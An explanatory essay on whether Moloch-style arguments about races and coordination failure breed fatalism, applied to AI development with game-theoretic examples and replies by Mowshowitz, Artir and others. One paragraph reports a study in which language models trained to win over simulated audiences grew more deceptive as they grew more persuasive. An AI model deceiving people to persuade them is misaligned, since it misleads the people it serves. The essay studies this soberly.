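# The fatalism objection to Moloch-style arguments about coordination failure

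## What is a Moloch-style argument, and why is it called fatalistic?

A Moloch-style argument traces an actual or expected bad outcome to competition that nobody involved wants. Several people, firms or countries each give up something they all value, because whoever keeps it falls behind whoever gives it up. People have made such arguments about overfishing, arms spending, low wages and, more recently, the development of artificial intelligence. Critics who raise the fatalism objection say that talk of inescapable races makes listeners fatalistic, meaning that they come to believe an outcome will happen whatever anyone does.

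A coordination failure is an outcome that everyone involved likes less than another they could reach by acting together. A multipolar trap is a situation that tends to produce such failures because competition pushes each of several actors to give up something they all value.

The name comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" (1956), which blames modern misery on Moloch, the biblical god of child sacrifice. The blogger Scott Alexander then made Moloch a symbol of bad incentives in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". He chose the image, in a passage quoted by the Language Log post *Moloch's bargain*, because picturing the system as an agent makes it obvious how unlike an agent it is.

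### A lake with a thousand fish farms

The essay's best-known illustration is about fish farms on a lake. Alexander first used it about two years earlier, in a critique of libertarianism later reposted as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). A thousand identical fish farms, owned by competing companies, each earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste pollutes the water and costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, none makes any money. Then someone invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. Every farm installs one, the water clears, and each farm makes $700 a month.

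One owner, Steve, gets tired of paying for his filter and switches it off. He now makes $999 and everyone else makes $699. His neighbours notice and start switching off their own filters. By the time 400 filters are off, Steve makes $600, which is less than the $700 he would make if all the filters were running, and the farms that still filter make $300. So Steve proposes a Filter Pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who then makes $999 while the others make $699, and owners start switching off their filters again.

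The owners need not be villains for this to happen, because switching off a filter pays each of them whatever the others do. Suppose that *k* other farms are polluting. An owner makes 700 − *k* dollars a month with the filter on and 999 − *k* with it off, a difference of $299 whatever *k* is. But each switch-off costs the other 999 farms $1 each, which leaves the farms as a group $700 a month poorer. Once 301 filters are off, even the polluters make less than they would if everyone filtered. When all the filters are off, profits are zero, and an owner who alone switched a filter back on would lose $299 a month. Game theorists call such a state an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone.

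The slide from $700 to nothing is a race to the bottom, in which rivals match one another's sacrifices until none has an advantage and all are worse off. *Moloch*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes a milder case. Scientists spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with colleagues who are doing the same. They end up with less time for science and no more grant money than before. If they all promised to limit the hours they spend on applications, each would have a reason to cheat.

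Alexander originally told the lake story to argue that problems of this kind need regulation. The remedy in the FAQ is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who does not filter. Alexander cites fisheries with government quotas as evidence that enforcement works.

### From the lake to AI

When the argument is applied to AI, caution takes the place of the filter. Companies and governments that fear the result build faster anyway, because their rivals do. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the puzzle this is meant to solve, which is why development speeds up even though leading researchers warn of catastrophe and the big laboratories pledge to be careful. A Moloch-style argument can explain this without assuming that the warnings or the pledges are insincere.

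In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) gathered the views of 37 early signatories and interviewed 21 of them. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had blamed Moloch by name for the pace of AI. Others described the same mechanism without the name. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought the companies had no interest in destroying the world but would probably not pause, partly because none trusted the others to do the same.

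States fear that a rival will be the first to build superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all intellectual work, and will use it to dominate everyone else. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that this prospect could by itself set off an arms race and a race to the bottom on safety. They also observe that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, although many in Washington talk as if a race were under way. If they are right, the United States may be responding to a race that China has not yet joined.

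AI also differs from the lake example because Steve's gain from polluting is a known $299, while nobody knows the corresponding figure for AI. It may be negative, because a country that rushes to build a system it cannot control has not obviously won anything. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that it is not clear that going fast serves even the selfish interests of those who do it. Grace grants that people are plainly racing, but notes that a group of champions playing aggressive chess need not be at a tournament. A multipolar trap requires the sacrifice to bring an advantage, and the fact that people are moving fast does not establish that it does.

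### The objection in three claims

The lake example implies that the filters will stay off as long as nothing changes what the owners gain and lose, not that they will stay off forever. People who retell the story often drop that condition. In The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, the argument is that even if the people building AI wanted to stop, "the system cannot allow it": staff would leave for competitors, investors would sue, and China would carry on. Struckman and Kupiec themselves write of an "unslowable race". Such language amounts to an inevitability claim, a public statement that a race will happen or continue whatever anyone does.

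A Moloch-style argument can be read as a diagnosis or as a prediction. Read as a diagnosis, it identifies the incentives that produce the outcome, and so what would have to change. Read as a prediction, it claims that the outcome will occur. Critics mainly object to the prediction, though some think the diagnosis is already too gloomy. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, an early reply on the blog Nintil, discusses Alexander's imaginary country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must kill anyone who refuses or objects. Everyone hates these rules, but nobody dares to break them. The reply imagines someone calling the rules senseless at a family dinner. Their relatives would not kill them for it. They would tell their friends, and the rules would collapse. The reply concedes that the horror would last if people had only the two rules and no families, so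 the disagreement is about how often real life lacks such ties.

Pessimism, however, is a vaguer charge than fatalism. The fatalism objection contains at least three separate claims, and *The Narrow Path*, a talk by the technology critic Tristan Harris (2025), touches on all of them within a few minutes. The claims concern different people and need different evidence, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

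The discouragement claim is that voters, officials, researchers and employees who might otherwise push for limits stop trying to end a race when they are told it is inescapable. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the pressure as partly cultural, because few people want to question technical progress where others take it to be inevitable and good. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds something similar in diplomacy. Governments all profess support for responsible AI, but they delay or weaken anything binding when they treat AI as an arms race, and the G7 countries made their reports on advanced models voluntary so that no member would hold back its own industry. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of telling people that the race is inescapable, since a government may sign weak agreements either because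 it thinks strong ones are hopeless or because it wants to win.

The signatories of the pause letter are a difficult case for the discouragement claim. Hardly any of those Struckman and Kupiec heard from expected a pause, and none they spoke to was strongly confident that one was realistic. Their low expectations of this one remedy did not stop them from signing, whether to alert regulators and the public or to give cautious companies some cover. But Struckman and Kupiec wrote only to people who had signed, so their sample would miss anyone who was too pessimistic to sign.

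The self-fulfilment claim is that competitors who expect a race start racing, which would make the forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy, one that comes true because people believed it and acted on it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, treated the story of a race as a source of risk alongside an actual race, and the scholarly essay collection *Myth, Power, and Agency* applies the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy to military AI. The claim fails on Alexander's lake, where owners each gain $299 by switching off their filters, whatever they expect their neighbours to do. Expectations can start a race only among actors who would hold back if they trusted the others to do so, and whether AI developers are in that position depends on their payoffs.

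A related claim is easily confused with this one. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who warned of imminent, world-changing AI sped up what they wanted to slow, because they gave the companies free publicity and helped to convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation. Warnings of this kind make AI look valuable, so they could move an official who didn't expect anyone else to race. Marcus's evidence is mostly the order of events, and on the crucial step, why the US government became so aggressive, Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason.

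The excuse claim is that participants cite the trap to justify taking part. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports an argument by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, that the United States and China are not really in a race at present, but that American companies have used talk of one to attract resources and justify lighter regulation. The Nintil reply makes the point more generally, using sweatshops as an example. An owner may be a decent person who pays badly because competitors would ruin anyone who paid more. Or the owner may simply not care about the workers, in which case the low wages reflect a preference rather than a coordination problem.

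Both owners would give the same speech, so the speech alone can't distinguish them. Showing that the excuse is accurate doesn't help either. When 400 filters are off, Steve can truthfully say that switching his back on would cost $299 a month and barely change the water. That is a fair defence of refusing to filter alone, but not of refusing to sign a pact that would bind everyone. A participant who blames the trap while resisting common rules gives others reason to be suspicious.

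### The reply, and what each side has to show

Defenders answer that identifying a trap is the first step toward escaping it. Someone who thinks the farms pollute because their owners are wicked will appeal to conscience and fail, while someone who has worked out the incentives knows that any reliable fine above $299 a month would make filtering the better choice for every owner on the lake. Harris combines this reply with the objection. In the talk, Harris makes the Moloch-style argument that competitive pressures reward companies for cutting corners, but adds that calling a course "inevitable" stifles action, while calling it "difficult" leaves room for action. Harris also says that "clarity generates agency", because once everyone knows that everyone else thinks the present course is mad, it becomes rational to look for another one together.

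To support the discouragement claim, critics would have to show that people who hear that a race is inescapable do less about it than similar people who hear that the same race is hard to stop. Showing that inactive people are gloomy is not enough, since inactivity could just as easily cause the gloom. To support the self-fulfilment claim, critics need a decision to race that would have gone the other way if the people making it had expected their rivals to show restraint. To support the excuse claim, they need to compare what people say with what they do, especially when someone offers a rule that would bind their rivals too.

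Defenders, for their part, need to show that the trap exists, meaning that rivals really would carry on and that there is an advantage to gain. They also need to show that audiences take the argument as a diagnosis, because a careful reading does little good if almost nobody adopts it. Even a correct diagnosis may discourage people. An owner on the lake could understand the $299 and still conclude that nobody at the other 999 farms has the power to collect the fine.

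## Does the argument describe a trap or predict that no one will escape it?

Most of Alexander's essay describes traps and explains what keeps people out of them. A later part forecasts that these protections will fail as technology improves, and offers only one escape, a superintelligence that shares human values. This isn't strictly fatalism, because it leaves a way out, but readers who think that way out is hopeless will reach much the same conclusion as a fatalist.

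### What holds traps back, according to Alexander

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) gives fourteen examples of traps. In the first ten, competition is so intense that anyone who keeps a value that hinders them loses to those who drop it. In one example, the first rats on an island have plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. Once the island is full, rats that give up art to look for food leave more surviving young, and after some generations no artists are left. In the other four examples, which include education and the US Congress, something such as social stigma limits the competition, and people waste a great deal but still live above bare survival.

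Alexander then asks why the world is not much worse than it is, and gives four reasons. The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have plenty to eat until others arrive and breed and the surplus is gone. He thinks humanity is living off a similar surplus now. The second is physical limits. A slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, which limits how cruel he can profitably be. The third is that competition often serves human values. A coffee plantation, for example, has to please its customers and attract workers. The fourth is that people can coordinate, which for Alexander means making agreements and enforcing them. Governments do this, as do schools, guilds and groups of friends who shun cheats.

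Alexander calls coordination the only good reason of the four, and he expects technology to weaken all of them. Stimulants and satellite tracking would let the slave owner push people further. Minds that could copy themselves would quickly use up any surplus. A plantation with coffee-picking robots would no longer have to attract workers. Technology might help coordination at first, since the internet helps people organise. But coordination works only while the people coordinating hold most of the force, and a superintelligence would hold more than they do.

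Alexander also thinks that one careful country could not opt out of the competition. If it bans dangerous technologies, its rivals will develop them anyway, and it must then lose to them, copy them or spend ever more on defending itself. His proposed escape is a "Gardener", a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress every competing process. Unlike a fine for polluters, this remedy requires people to build the most powerful technology there is and to get it right, while many of those who now cite Moloch want people to hold off building it.

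### Four statements about a trap

Someone who blames a trap for an outcome, X, might mean any of four things:

1. Tendency: these incentives push towards X.
2. Conditional forecast: X will happen unless Y changes.
3. Flat forecast: X will happen.
4. Fatalism: X will happen whatever we do.

Suppose X is AI companies releasing new systems before testing them properly, and Y is the lack of a law requiring tests. The tendency statement is false if early release brings no advantage, perhaps because customers abandon companies whose systems fail. The statement can still be true if the companies test carefully, since something else may be outweighing the pressure to release early.

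The conditional forecast is false if the companies test properly even though no law has passed, but not if they start testing after a law passes. How specific Y is therefore matters, because a speaker who says only that *something* must change can never be wrong. Alexander comes close to this when he writes of Moloch that "unless something changes it will be his victory and not ours".

The unconditional forecast is false if the companies test properly for any reason. It needs a date, because without one its defenders can always say that the time has not come yet. It can also be true even if people could have prevented the outcome. A doctor may correctly predict that a patient will keep smoking without believing that the patient is unable to stop.

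Fatalism is false if people could do something that would prevent X, even if they never do it. A critic can therefore refute fatalism while agreeing that X will happen. The doctor's prediction about the smoker is pessimistic but not fatalistic.

To get from "the trap will persist unless a certain condition changes" to "the trap will persist", we must add the premise that the condition will not change. Fatalism requires the stronger premise that nobody can change it. Fatalism therefore implies that the trap will persist, but someone can predict that without being a fatalist. An analysis of incentives does not by itself establish either premise.

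All four kinds of statement appear in Alexander's essay, or seem to. The fourteen examples are mostly about tendencies, as is a passage saying that institutions are shaped by people's incentives the way rivers are shaped by the land. He adds that people can dig canals, though only when they have an incentive to. His forecasts about technology are conditional. "Absent an extraordinary effort to divert it", he writes, the river reaches the sea, by which he means the destruction of everything people value. The ending is conditional too. Moloch offers power in exchange for what people love most, and Alexander concludes that "we need to close the offer" because he thinks nobody will be able to resist it while it stands.

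He states one of his forecasts without qualification: "In the very near future, we are going to lift something to Heaven." He means that someone will build a superintelligence, and he leaves open only whether it will be a good one.

In the two passages where Alexander sounds fatalistic, he is saying that an actor cannot escape alone. When he says that Moloch sets business practices and "no one else has any choice in the matter", he is describing a firm surrounded by competitors. He answers the plan for one careful country with "Gotcha! You die anyway!" because that country is surrounded by rivals. The claim that actors cannot escape even by working together is much stronger, and his own solution shows that he does not believe it.

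Describing a trap is easy to confuse with predicting that no one will escape it, because the person who hears the argument is usually acting alone. A researcher at an AI company may be right that someone else would do the same work if she resigned. That does not mean the researchers at all the companies could change nothing by acting together.

### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers argued about a similar confusion. In *On Fate*, written in 44 BC, Cicero records an argument the Greeks called "idle" because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. A sick man reasons that he is fated either to recover or not to recover, and that whichever is fated will happen whether or not he calls a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

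Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, believed that fate governs everything, but he rejected this argument. He replied that some outcomes are fated only together with the actions that lead to them. It is absurd to say that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent, since nobody can wrestle alone. Similarly, if the sick man is fated to recover *by* calling a doctor, the call is fated too.

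The mistake lies in the words "whether or not". If it is true that the man will recover, then he recovers in the actual course of events, in which he may well call a doctor. It doesn't follow that he would have recovered without calling one. Likewise, the flat forecast doesn't imply fatalism. Even somebody who knew for sure that AI companies would keep racing couldn't infer that they would have done so whatever laws had been passed.

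This reply makes trouble for some of the people who use forecasts as well. Suppose an analyst predicts that a race will continue because governments will do nothing to stop it. The governments' inaction is then part of the predicted chain of events. An official who cites the forecast as a reason for doing nothing has made the sick man's mistake, since the forecast was only ever as good as the assumption that officials like him would not act. (Whether such forecasts also cause the inaction is a separate matter.)

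Chrysippus showed only that calling a doctor *might* matter, since some patients die whichever doctor they call. So the idle argument doesn't support fatalism, but its failure doesn't show that a particular trap has a remedy. One has to look at how often people get out of real traps to judge that.

### Mowshowitz and the assumption of perfect competition

In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz traced the despair to the assumption that nearly everything works like a perfectly competitive market, at least in the long run. Such a market has many buyers and sellers, identical products, complete information and no barriers to new firms. These conditions push the price down to the cost of producing one more unit. A firm then has no money to spare, so it goes under if it pays its workers more than it has to. In his view, people who despair conclude that competitors must make every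 sacrifice that brings an advantage, and that things will therefore become terrible, probably soon.

One of Mowshowitz's examples is a passage in which Alexander imagines that coffee plantations discover a pesticide that raises their yields but makes customers sick. Neither the customers nor the government know about it yet, and Alexander concludes that "of course" the customers' interests will be sacrificed. That would follow if every plantation were one bad harvest from ruin, but a plantation with some profit to spare, or a reputation to protect, could choose not to use the pesticide.

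Mowshowitz then compares each of the fourteen examples with the world. People do not regularly find poison in their coffee. Employers often pay more than the minimum wage. Most countries keep military spending to a reasonable share of their economies, and the United States complained for years that its allies spent too little, which is hard to explain if arms races force everyone to spend all they can. Scientists have worked together to expose poor statistical methods. Local governments regularly pass rules that businesses dislike, though Mowshowitz more or less concedes the example of Congress.

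The list contains no figures, and several of its items are impressions. It also doesn't refute Alexander's conditional forecast. He had already given four reasons why the world is not as bad as his examples suggest, so he would expect coffee to be safe for now. He worries about what will happen once technology has worn away those protections, and observations of the present can't settle that.

They do count against people who talk as if existing incentives already guaranteed ruin, and Mowshowitz says that people often talk and act that way. He argues that if things keep turning out better than the incentives would lead us to expect, this is not luck, and we should find out what is causing it. Alexander's essay spends only a few lines on this question, naming the opposing force Elua, after a god of love in a series of fantasy novels.

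Mowshowitz also suggests that people who sacrifice everything they value usually gain little efficiency by it, and do it so that others will notice. He says this claim still needs justifying. If it is true, some apparent traps have been misdiagnosed. For example, if junior lawyers work until midnight mainly to look committed, a partner could shorten their hours by praising people who go home, without any agreement between rival firms.

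Mowshowitz largely agrees with Alexander about AI, however. Mowshowitz grants that the resistance that has worked so far would not be enough against artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) or anything else that pursues a goal as forcefully. The rebuttal covers "shorter term problems that don't involve such things".

### Can people talk their way out?

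In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog post from late 2015, Artir thinks that the people in Alexander's examples are more selfish than real people and talk to each other less. Artir suggests that making them 95% selfish instead of 100% would change most of the results. Artir cites an experiment in which actual prisoners often cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Most such dilemmas in ordinary life also repeat, so someone who cheats has to deal with the victim again.

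Other examples depend on ignorance. In a dollar auction the runner-up also has to pay, so two bidders can drive each other to offer far more than a dollar for a dollar. Artir points out that one person in the room can prevent this by explaining how the bidding will escalate. Firms can also escape by colluding. Makers of old-fashioned television tubes, competing fiercely for a shrinking market, formed a cartel to cut production in an orderly way. This helped the manufacturers, but it might have been worse for their customers than continued competition.

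For the fish farms, Artir proposes a contract that takes effect only if all thousand owners sign it, so nobody can refuse and still enjoy clean water at the others' expense. An owner who signs can expect $700 a month, but a single refusal leaves everyone at zero profit. Once the contract is in force, a court fines anyone who switches off a filter.

One stubborn owner could still demand *P* dollars from each of the others in return for signing. He would then make 700 + 999*P* dollars, and each of the others would make 700 − *P* dollars. The total is $700,000 either way, so his demand changes how the money is divided but not how much the group gains from the contract. Artir would leave it to the courts to decide whether the owner had a right to pollute.

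This works well against a single holdout who asks for less than $700 from each neighbour. If many owners hold out at once, their demands can add up to more than there is to share, and the deal may collapse. The contract also needs a court that the owners cannot ignore. Artir readily accepts this, and distinguishes governance, which can be small and specific, from an all-purpose government. Alexander would call the arrangement coordination. They disagree mostly about how easy such arrangements are to set up. Rival states find it hard because no court above them can collect a fine.

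The country of compulsory electric shocks is a harder test of the idea that people can escape a trap by talking to each other. One commenter disputed Artir's assumption that nobody would betray the dissenter. If each listener independently has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, a dissenter who confides in five relatives has about a 77% chance of surviving, and one who confides in fifty people has about an 8% chance. The danger falls as dissent spreads, since many would-be killers turn out to be dissenters themselves. But someone has to speak first, and understanding the trap does not make that safer.

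Artir replies to the river comparison that people with the same incentives do not all behave alike. If they did, a country could become like Finland by copying Finland's incentives, and Artir doubts that this would work in Liberia. People's beliefs about fairness also limit what they will tolerate. This is a good objection to predicting an outcome from incentives alone. But it doesn't always favour optimism, because beliefs about fairness can also keep a bad custom going.

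Artir's most useful point may be that "Moloch" covers several different problems, including ignorance, irrationality and bad incentives. Alexander's essay begins with problems that have known solutions and ends with two that do not, a world of copied minds and a hostile superintelligence. Calling them all Moloch makes the everyday problems look as hopeless as those two. Artir questions parts of the AI forecast, asking why designers could not build a superintelligence that respects people's rights, but solves neither of the last two problems. Like Mowshowitz, Artir therefore argues more convincingly against despair about wages or coffee than against despair about superintelligence, the subject on which people now most often invoke Moloch.

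Alexander later gave a more balanced account of competition. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), he uses "Moloch" for total competition and "Slack", a term he credits to Mowshowitz, for the total absence of competition. He argues that a species improves fastest somewhere between the two, and that neither is stronger than the other. In 2014, he had predicted that competition would win in the end unless a superintelligence stopped it. The 2020 essay softens his general view of competition but doesn't withdraw the forecast about AI, because it is about how well things improve under pressure. Critics have since made a version of the fatalism objection to AI 2027, a 2025 scenario he helped write.

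### Two arguments about AI

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a careful argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. As AI systems take over these roles, that dependence weakens, and so does people's influence. This can happen without a sudden takeover. Each company or government that replaces people with cheaper systems may be making a sensible decision, and one that refuses may fall behind.

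This is the situation in Alexander's coffee plantation example, extended to a whole society, with robots replacing the workers. Kulveit and colleagues say that the process *could* lead to an irreversible loss of human influence, and they call for research and governance to prevent it. Their forecast is therefore conditional, and one could test it by looking for institutions that kept serving people they no longer needed. They also write that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The lack of a plan in 2025 reflects how much work people had done by then. It is only weak evidence about what they could do with more work, though a discouraged reader could easily take it to mean that no plan is possible.

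Arkimedz's *Understanding Moloch* (2023) notes that Moloch came up several times when Max Tegmark, whose institute published the 2023 pause letter, discussed the call to slow down with the podcaster Lex Fridman. In *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...* (2023), the sociologist Mark Carrigan says Moloch in that conversation meant a race towards a goal that has "a tremendous payoff" and "guarantees our destruction".

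Reaching the goal guarantees destruction, but racers who stop short of it survive, so the last three words sound fatalistic only when read alone. The letter makes sense only on this reading. It asked every laboratory to pause together, in a way outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. This is a conditional forecast with an unusually specific Y. Alexander had used the image to recommend building the right superintelligence, whereas Tegmark used it to recommend nearly the opposite, which was to stop and wait.

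Carrigan complains that Tegmark explained competition between companies with folklore and never mentioned capitalism. The complaint has some merit, because blaming Moloch names the difficulty without saying where it comes from, while blaming investors or the law on directors' duties at least identifies something a legislature could change. But it fits the interview better than the letter, which did say who should do what. "Capitalism" may also be no easier to act on than "Moloch", and it leaves out the rivalry between governments.

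The post *Moloch's bargain* discusses a 2025 experimental paper of the same name by El and Zou, who found that language models trained to win over simulated audiences became more deceptive as they became more persuasive. The result supports the claim that competition tends to make AI systems more deceptive. By itself it does not support a forecast that they will become so, because developers might test for deception or customers might punish it.

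### Do readers hear "whatever we do"?

Critics could accept all of these distinctions but answer that few readers make them, and that people who hear "X will happen unless Y changes" remember "X will happen whatever we do". An "unless" clause is easy to forget, especially when the rest of the passage is about a god who eats children, and it can be so demanding that it hardly seems to count. For a reader who is told that only a benevolent superintelligence can save humanity, and who has no idea how to build one, the conditional forecast is about as discouraging as a fatalistic one. Artir thought many readers reacted this way and finished the essay feeling that the world was absurd and that there was no way out.

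Readers' later responses are more mixed. The clearest example of a reader turning the description into a prediction is *Moloch and multi-level selection*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In it, a newcomer summarises Alexander as saying that scenarios like the rats' island are "inevitable", and reduces his conditions to "a few exceptions". But the newcomer's next point in the summary is that we should fight to keep the good things in society, and the post was meant to rebut the essay.

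A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Meditations on Moloch* praises the essay for showing that much of what is wrong with the world is "the fault of no one". This conclusion is closer to the excuse claim than to fatalism. It also goes beyond the essay, since Alexander says that capitalists sometimes *are* greedy.

Other readers took the argument as a diagnosis. *Moloch*, the post about scientists and their grant applications, reports that researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a centre at Oxford University, were thinking of studying the idea. Despite its title, the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023) included questions about how to avoid such situations and how to get out of them.

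These few examples show that the slide happens and that it isn't automatic, but not how common it is. People who write posts, plan research or record podcasts about a problem are unlikely to have given up on it, and a reader who gave up in despair after reading the essay would have left no record.

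## When can predicting a race bring the race about?

Some readers of a Moloch-style argument may give up. Others may be competitors who start racing because they have heard that a race is coming. Whether a forecast can have that effect depends on the competitors' payoffs.

### A sound bank fails

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and illustrated it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with an imaginary bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. A couple of dozen customers queue to take their money out, others see the queue and join it, and within two days the bank has failed.

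The rumour was false when it started, but people made it true by acting on it. In another of Merton's examples, closer to an arms race, the leaders of two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and weapons pile up until the expectation of war helps to cause one. Whoever predicted the war can then cite events as proof that they were right from the beginning.

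Some predictions that come true would have come true even if nobody had believed them. A bank that has already lost its depositors' money will fail whether or not they rush to withdraw it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore asks whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. This is hard to tell because a sound bank ruined by a panic and an insolvent bank look much the same on the day they close. Economic historians check whether the bank's earlier finances or an outside shock could have predicted its failure, and suspect a panic if neither could.

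Biggs's second condition is that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is going on. The depositors do not realise that their own withdrawals ruined the bank. British drivers, by contrast, know that they keep left only because everyone else does, so Biggs counts this as a convention instead of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The driving example suggests that understanding a trap may not free people from it. A driver who knows that keeping left is arbitrary would still be foolish to switch sides alone. Similarly, two companies that knew they were racing only because of mutual suspicion would each have a reason to keep racing for as long as the suspicion lasted.

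### Two developers and a belief threshold

Suppose two AI developers must each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to race or to hold back until they have finished their safety tests. The numbers below are the payoffs for each developer, and they cover everything it cares about, including its own safety.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
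| Race | 3 | 2 |

If one developer holds back, the other does better by holding back too (4 against 3), perhaps because being first with an untested system brings more danger than profit. If one races, the other does better by racing (2 against 0). This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. It has two equilibria, one where both developers hold back and one where both race, and both developers prefer the first.

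Let *p* be the probability, in one developer's opinion, that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, which means when *p* is more than 2/3. This is the belief threshold, the lowest probability of the other's cooperation at which cooperating is the better choice. (At exactly 2/3 the two choices are equally good.)

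Suppose both developers start with *p* at 0.75. Holding back is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so they hold back. Then a respected analyst announces that a race has begun, and both developers' *p* falls to 0.6. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and get 2 each instead of 4. The announcement has become true, although it was false when the analyst made it. *p* will soon fall below 0.6, because each developer can work out that the other has heard the same announcement and drawn the same conclusion.

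The announcement would have changed nothing if it had lowered *p* from 0.95 to 0.8, or from 0.5 to 0.3. Forecasts of a race cause harm when the developers trust each other just enough to hold back. By the same arithmetic, believable news that a rival is being careful could raise *p* from 0.6 to 0.75 and stop a race.

A government can lower the threshold by promising to compensate any developer that holds back while its rival races. If the compensation raises the 0 in the table to 1, holding back is worth 1 + 3*p* and the threshold falls to 1/2. At *p* = 0.6, holding back is then worth 2.8 and racing is still worth 2.6, so the analyst's announcement no longer starts a race. If the compensation raises the 0 to 2, holding back is better whenever there is any chance that the other developer will hold back too.

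Deposit insurance works in much the same way, since an insured depositor who leaves their money in the bank during a panic loses nothing. Merton reported that an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance, the average was 28. Insurance does not explain the whole drop, because other banking laws arrived with it and many weak banks had already closed. But Merton seems right that self-fulfilling prophecies come true only where nobody has built institutions to prevent it, and that education and goodwill are unlikely to do much against them. He blamed "social fatalism", the idea that panics are simply human nature, for keeping people from building such institutions.

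### When a forecast makes no difference

If racing alone pays 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first developer to finish captures the whole market, then racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Holding back is still worth 4*p*, so racing is better by 2 − *p*, which is at least 1.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. When each developer thinks there is a 0.75 chance that the other will hold back, racing is worth 4.25 and holding back 3. After the analyst's forecast lowers that chance to 0.6, racing is worth 3.8 and holding back 2.4, so both developers race with or without the forecast. Each would race even if certain that the other was holding back. The forecast is accurate, and its effect on the rivals' expectations does no harm. The owners on Alexander's lake are in the same position.

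These calculations treat the other developer's choice as fixed while the first developer decides. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) instead considers institutions that can partly see how each other will decide, so that one's choice may depend on what it foresees of the other's. It concludes that self-fulfilling prophecies might then arise even if the institutions meet only once. But few companies, and fewer states, let their rivals watch them decide.

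A more common reason expectations matter is that rivals usually meet again. Suppose the developers play the prisoner's dilemma every year with no fixed end, and each values a payoff next year at a fraction *d* of the same payoff this year. Each holds back until the other races, then races forever.

A developer that breaks the rule gets 5 instead of 4 this year, a gain of 1. In every later year it gets 2 instead of 4, a loss of 2. If each year counts *d* times as much as the one before, with *d* less than 1, those losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least as large as the gain when *d* is 1/3 or more. Developers who give the future that much weight can therefore keep restraining themselves out of self-interest, without a court or a treaty.

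They can also race every year, since a developer that expects its rival to race forever gains nothing by holding back. So the repeated game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and expectations help to determine which one occurs. Take *d* as 1/2, and let *q* be the probability that the other developer follows the rule rather than racing from the start. Following the rule is worth 8 against a rival that also follows it and 2 against one that always races, or 2 + 6*q* on average. Racing from the start is worth 7 and 4 against the same rivals, or 4 + 3*q* on average. Following the rule is therefore better only if *q* is above 2/3, the same threshold as in the first game, and an announcement that lowers *q* from 0.75 to 0.6 again starts a race. The threshold is lower for more patient developers, and is only about 0.1 if *d* is 0.9.

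The fraction *d* also reflects how likely the developers think another round is. A forecast could therefore start a race without changing anyone's opinion of the rival's intentions. If it convinces developers that whoever wins the next round will win for good, *d* may drop below 1/3, and then they won't keep to the rule however much they trust each other.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

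In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so make it wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the reply that Grunberg and Modigliani made in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They distinguished private predictions, which influence nobody, from public ones, which may change what people do, and showed that a public prediction can still come true if it already allows for people's reaction to it. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts in the same year.

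Let *x* be the share of firms that a forecaster says will race, and let *R*(*x*) be the share that actually race once they have heard the forecast. The forecast comes true if *R*(*x*) = *x*, which makes *x* a fixed point of *R*. The actual share cannot be lower than a forecast of no firms or higher than a forecast of all firms, so a graph of *R*(*x*) starts on or above the diagonal line where forecast and outcome are equal, and ends on or below it. If the graph has no jumps, it must meet the line somewhere.

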